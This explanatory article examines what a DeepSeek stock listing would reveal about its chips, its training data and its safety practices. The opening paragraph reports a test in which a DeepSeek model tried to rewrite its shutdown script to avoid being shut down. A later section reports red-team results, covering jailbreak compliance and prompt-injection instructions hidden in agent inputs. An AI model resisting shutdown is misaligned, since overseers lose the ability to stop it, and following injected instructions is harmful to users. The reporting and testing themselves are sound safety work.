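Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, tested how a DeepSeek model behaved when it faced being shut down. The model tried to rewrite the shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them, ChinaTechNews reported. DeepSeek now plans to test every model without these safeguards before it publishes the weights. This is an important change for the company, because the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour May meeting, according to ChinaTalk.

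Open weights also make it easier to find such problems. Independent researchers can study a model's internal workings, test it without filters and repeat an experiment years later on the same copy. With a closed model, they depend on the company for access, and the company can change the model between tests. Security teams can also use open models to look for weaknesses in confidential systems without sending the code to anyone else. Under its policy, DeepSeek counts these defensive uses in favour of publication.

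Publishing a model's weights is easiest to justify when the model adds little to what people can already download. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, independent research on it would have to be very valuable to justify a release that nobody could undo. DeepSeek can instead keep a model closed at first, let selected researchers test it, and still publish the weights later.

A listing could lead DeepSeek to publish too little or too much. It might keep a fairly harmless model closed to protect its revenue, which would deprive researchers of a useful model to study without making anyone much safer. Or it might rush out a dangerous model's weights to top the download rankings and lift its share price after a release that disappointed investors. DeepSeek could quickly correct the first mistake by publishing the weights, but it couldn't undo the second, because people would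 already have copies.

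## What would a listing make DeepSeek disclose about chips, training data and safety?

A STAR Market prospectus would show how much DeepSeek spends on chips, though probably not who sells them. It would reveal less about the company's training data and very little about whether its models are dangerous, because disclosure rules are meant to help investors value the shares.

### What a listed company has to publish

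The Chinese securities regulator's Standard No. 57 (2023) sets out what a prospectus must contain. An applicant must report what share of its purchases each year came from its five largest suppliers. It must name any supplier that provided more than half of the total, was new to the top five, or would be hard to replace. Similar rules cover customers. The applicant must also break down its research spending and describe its core technical staff, major lawsuits, penalties and business risks.

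After listing, DeepSeek would have to include in its annual report a table giving the budget, progress and aim of each of its main research projects. It would also have to promptly announce anything likely to move its share price, such as a large lawsuit or the departure of a core researcher.

A company must leave out state secrets, and can leave out commercial secrets if publishing them would seriously harm its interests or expose someone else's confidential business. Before the IPO, the applicant has to justify each omission to the exchange, and its sponsor and lawyers give their own opinions. Under rules in force since July 2025, a listed company decides for itself what to omit, but must keep a record and send it to the regulator's local office and the exchange. It can replace a name with a code, give a total instead of details, or omit key figures. If a commercial secret leaks or rumours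 about it reach the market, the company has to disclose it.

### What Enflame told the exchange

Enflame, a Shanghai AI chip designer, has applied to list on the STAR Market with CITIC Securities as its sponsor. JRJ noted that CITIC has worked on a series of AI chip and robot IPOs. Its work for Enflame is therefore a fair guide to how it might handle a DeepSeek listing.

The exchange sent Enflame questions on 14 topics on 11 February 2026. Enflame's answers, in its *审核问询函之回复报告* (2026), fill more than 200 pages. The exchange asked which suppliers were new, which had only recently been founded, and which had sold Enflame goods worth more than their own registered capital, a possible sign of a front company.

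Enflame replied that its largest supplier in 2025, "Supplier A", was a memory-chip trader with registered capital of HK$10,000 (about $1,300). Supplier A sold it 208 million yuan of goods, or 22% of the year's purchases. "Supplier D", another trader with the same registered capital, provided a further 11%. Enflame said that A offered steady supply at a good price and that D had good sources. Hong Kong companies often have very little registered capital, so this does not prove anything improper. Readers learn that the two traders supplied a third of Enflame's purchases, but cannot find out who they are.

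Enflame also left out the quantities of memory chips and wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) that it bought, writing "according to orders" instead. It gave their total cost but reported their prices only as an index, with 2023 set at 100. It did not say when Supplier E, which packages and tests its chips, was founded or who owns it. It named the companies that assemble its circuit boards. Most of the suppliers it identified only by code provide wafers, memory or packaging, where US export controls are most likely to cause trouble.

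Enflame named Tencent, whose direct purchases equalled about 78% of Enflame's 2025 revenue, but identified most other customers only by codes. In one table, it listed the computing power and memory of six Nvidia and AMD chips but described its own two products only as being at a leading level in China.

Some of the code names are easy to guess. Enflame described an "industry company A" that dominates sales to telecoms operators and government bodies. Most readers in the industry would take this to be Huawei's chip arm, which Enflame elsewhere named as the largest Chinese supplier of AI accelerator cards.

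The sponsor, CITIC, and the auditor visited customers who accounted for at least 85% of each year's main revenue, and wrote to customers to confirm the sales. Investors who cannot identify "Customer A" rely on CITIC's word that it exists and bought the goods.

### Where DeepSeek's chips come from

DeepSeek has been fairly open about its older hardware. It trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, according to the model's technical report. It wrote in September 2025, in material published with the R1 paper in *Nature*, that it had also used A100s for preparatory work. The US government restricted sales of A100s to China in October 2022, after High-Flyer had bought its own, and sales of H800s a year later. Owning these chips is therefore not evidence that DeepSeek broke any rule.

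Nvidia's Blackwell chips are more awkward, because selling them to China requires an American licence under the 2023 rules. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using smuggled ones. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and thought it far-fetched. Two months later, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia, but did not explain how the company had got them. DeepSeek could also have rented Blackwell chips in another country, which American rules have generally allowed.

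A prospectus would narrow the range of estimates for how many chips DeepSeek has bought, even if it replaced every supplier's name with a code. The accounts would list rent, equipment and buildings separately. The reported 11 billion yuan of infrastructure spending from January to July 2026 already limits how many chips DeepSeek could have bought in that period. At 15 million yuan for a server with eight B300s, the price before the autumn increase, the whole sum would have bought about 5,900 of these chips. That is far short of the 50,000 similar chips that Liang Wenfeng thought DeepSeek would need to match the largest American model. Audited figures for servers alone would allow a much better estimate.

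DeepSeek would have its strongest case for secrecy over the identity of its chip sellers. If it named a dealer that had supplied restricted chips, American investigators could pursue the dealer, and the US Commerce Department could put it on the Entity List, which would require American companies to get a licence to supply it. DeepSeek would then lose a source of chips, which would hurt its investors. The exchange would probably let DeepSeek use codes instead of names for such suppliers, as it has let other chip buyers do, though it might insist on knowing whether DeepSeek depended on just one or two of them.

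Naming Huawei as a chip supplier would be less risky, because its supply of chips to DeepSeek is widely reported. But the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using certain Huawei Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. The warning has little force inside China, but it could matter to a DeepSeek supplier or customer with business in the United States.

DeepSeek might describe export controls much as Enflame did. Enflame acknowledged that some key materials and services came from foreign suppliers and that controls could cut them off. It also said that its main products were not affected and that it was building up stocks and working with Chinese suppliers. DeepSeek could give a similar warning without admitting that it had ever bought a restricted chip. The risk is growing, as Washington said on 16 November that it would further limit China's access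 to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation.

Enflame told the exchange that foreign chips still dominate the initial training of models with a trillion parameters or more, and CITIC endorsed that reply. CITIC would therefore find it difficult to support a claim in a DeepSeek prospectus that the company no longer needed Nvidia, unless it could show what had changed.

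### Did DeepSeek train on American models?

On 8 September 2026, the day before Reuters reported that DeepSeek had hired CITIC, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accept that the technique is legitimate in itself, but allege that the six companies used it to extract restricted abilities from American models, in breach of the terms of use, and disguised where the requests came from.

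The agencies allege that DeepSeek has run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to extract reasoning and specialised skills from other companies' models and use them to train V3 and R1. They say the six companies together took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Requests went through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies, which hid the users' locations. Some prompts asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had just given, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. That could recover reasoning the American developer had chosen to hide.

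The agencies also say DeepSeek's best-known number, the $5.6 million training cost for V3, leaves out the cost of data the company obtained through distillation.

The accusation predates the advisory. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. OpenAI and Anthropic both named DeepSeek in early 2026, and the White House made its own accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then sent a cable asking American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, TechRadar reported.

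DeepSeek did not respond to questions about the advisory. It had given a partial answer a year earlier in the *Nature* material, where it wrote that V3's initial training used only ordinary web pages and e-books. It said that some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly, but that it had not included such answers on purpose. It also denied that R1 had learned to reason by copying examples from OpenAI's models.

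Chinese officials defend distillation more than they deny it. When US Commerce Department officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, their counterparts called it a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific, according to a US official who described the exchange to Reuters. In September, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. The agencies that issued the advisory said the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns, but did not say it had ordered them.

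### How much distillation mattered

A US official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The numbers can support either side, depending on the stage of training. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than 0.1% of the total. But developers use far less data in the later stages, when they teach a model to reason and follow instructions, and a small number of very good examples can help a great deal. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for instance, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's largest open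 models.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had traced more than 150,000 exchanges with its models to DeepSeek, compared with over 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one of the later stages of R1's training, so the exchanges would equal almost a fifth of that set if each produced one usable example. But DeepSeek may have used them for a different model, and Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected.

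The best evidence against the American official's view is R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1. DeepSeek trained it on problems with rewards for correct answers, without worked examples of reasoning. Its score on a hard mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. Other laboratories have since got good results with similar methods. A model like R1 could evidently be built without distillation, although DeepSeek might still have used it to save time. Copied answers are also unlikely to have produced the efficient attention design behind DeepSeek's low prices.

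Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, has argued that models built on distillation may not keep up as American companies get better at stopping it. If he is right, investors would want to know how much DeepSeek relies on distillation.

### What a prospectus could settle about the data

DeepSeek would have to address the accusation, since a warning from three US agencies could affect its business. At a minimum, it could list the allegation among its risks and deny it in general terms. Chinese rules on generative AI already require developers to train on data from lawful sources, so DeepSeek would need to explain how it complies. If it applied under the fifth listing standard, it would also have to satisfy the exchange that it develops its own models.

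A denial in a prospectus would be more credible than one in a technical paper. Under China's securities law, a company that has sold shares while hiding an important fact can be fined between 10% and 100% of the money it raised. For a 67 billion yuan offering, the fine would be at least 6.7 billion yuan. Investors could also sue, and CITIC could be liable if its checks were careless. DeepSeek's lawyers might therefore prefer a narrower statement, perhaps that no court has found against the company.

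The exchange probably would not press much harder. Most of the evidence of distillation is on the servers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have little reason to share it with a Chinese stock exchange. Chinese officials also regard distillation as normal. The exchange could still ask for facts that DeepSeek's auditor can check, such as how much it paid for data each year and whether it bought access to foreign models through resellers. Even approximate answers would add to what DeepSeek has published about its data.

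### American money and American customers

The Next Web noted that governments often issue this kind of detailed advisory shortly before they discuss sanctions. A listing would not protect DeepSeek from sanctions, but the company might still be able to list under them. The chip designer Moore Threads had been on the Entity List for two years when it listed in Shanghai, and Z.ai was on it when it listed in Hong Kong.

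Since January 2025, the US Treasury has barred Americans from investing in a Chinese company that develops an AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Americans must report investments in companies developing models above 10²³ operations. A common estimate of a model's training operations is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses per token and *D* is the number of training tokens.

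| Model | Parameters per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| The larger model DeepSeek plans | about 150 billion | 14.8 trillion, if the same as V3 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

V3 alone would have required an American fund buying a private stake in DeepSeek to notify the Treasury. The planned model would put DeepSeek over the limit at which such investments are banned, and DeepSeek would probably train it on more data than V3.

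A listing would change this, because the Treasury's rule exempts shares that trade on a stock exchange, as long as the buyer gets no special rights. Americans who could not invest in DeepSeek privately could then buy its shares, in practice mostly through large institutions and index funds. The exemption may change, though. In December 2025, Congress gave the Treasury 450 days to write new investment rules, which would make them due in March 2027, before DeepSeek is likely to list.

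The Treasury also keeps a list of Chinese companies whose traded shares Americans may not own. It added the facial-recognition company SenseTime in December 2021, days before its Hong Kong IPO. SenseTime postponed the offering, excluded American investors and listed before the end of the month. Being added to the list would hurt DeepSeek even less, because it has hardly any foreign shareholders and would sell its shares in Shanghai.

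Restrictions on customers threaten DeepSeek's revenue more directly. The US defence budget law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to keep AI from DeepSeek and High-Flyer off its systems, and newer limits apply to civilian agencies. These customers probably never brought DeepSeek much money. A ban on private American companies using its API would cost it more, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much. A prospectus would help outsiders estimate the loss, because it has to break down revenue by region.

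### What DeepSeek would have to say about safety

DeepSeek published very little about safety when it released R1 in January 2025. The version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* eight months later included safety tests, which DeepSeek had expanded in response to reviewers' comments. DeepSeek rated the model alone as moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as safer with the filters DeepSeek uses on its own service. It acknowledged that users could trick the model into giving dangerous instructions, and that people who download the weights can remove its safeguards through further training.

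The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers also hid malicious instructions in material that agents built on the models had to read. Agents using DeepSeek's model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents using the American models.

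The centre belongs to a government that wants American AI to win. It tested downloaded weights without DeepSeek's filters, which is still a fair test of a model that anyone can download. All three models are now obsolete, so the results are of little use for judging V4 or V4.1-Flash, but they show why DeepSeek's own assessment of a model is not enough.

Chinese listing rules would not require DeepSeek to publish tests for dangerous abilities, because Standard No. 57 has no section on them. DeepSeek would have to describe safety problems that could hurt its business, for example by leading to a fine, a government ban or a lawsuit from an injured user. If its ethics committee found that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and DeepSeek quietly removed the ability before release, shareholders would probably never hear of it.

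The Shanghai exchange's 2024 guideline on sustainability reports comes closest to a safety rule. Companies in the exchange's main indexes must publish one of these reports every year, and DeepSeek would almost certainly be in those indexes. The guideline covers research ethics and mentions AI as a sensitive field. DeepSeek could meet it by describing its ethics committee and principles, without giving any test results.

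European law may require more of DeepSeek than the exchange would. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations normally counts as posing "systemic risk", even if its developer publishes the weights. The developer must test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report major incidents. DeepSeek's planned model would exceed that threshold, and the duties would apply if the company offered it in Europe, whether or not its shares were listed. But much of the detail would go to European officials rather than the public.

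### Would outsiders really know more?

A listing would reveal a great deal about DeepSeek as a business, because outsiders would see its audited accounts for the first time. It would also change how the company has to deal with leaks. As a private company, DeepSeek was free to leave Fan and Li's questions about the leaked transcript unanswered. If a document like that moved a listed company's shares, the exchange would expect the company to announce what was true. Once DeepSeek was listed, Liang also could not tell a private audience about sales forecasts or plans for a huge training run before disclosing them publicly.

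People worried about smuggled chips, copied data or dangerous models would learn less from a listing. Enflame's reply shows that a company can answer a pointed question at length and still withhold the most useful fact. DeepSeek would have at least as good a reason for secrecy as Enflame, and the government might treat some details of DeepSeek's chip supply as state secrets.

A listing could make DeepSeek less open in some ways. It chose to publish the number of chips it used for V3, the cost of the final training run and many details of its methods. After a listing, any published number could move the share price or support a lawsuit, so its lawyers might want to remove some of them. Enflame would not print the basic specifications of chips it was already selling.

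On balance, a listing would make DeepSeek more accountable about money but do little for its accountability on safety. Investors would get audited figures and a right to sue over false ones. Researchers would still learn more about whether a new model was dangerous by downloading and testing it than by reading the company's filings, as long as DeepSeek kept publishing the weights. The exchange's questions might help a little. Even if DeepSeek used codes in its replies, outsiders could see what the exchange had asked about its chips and data, and which details the company had refused to make public.
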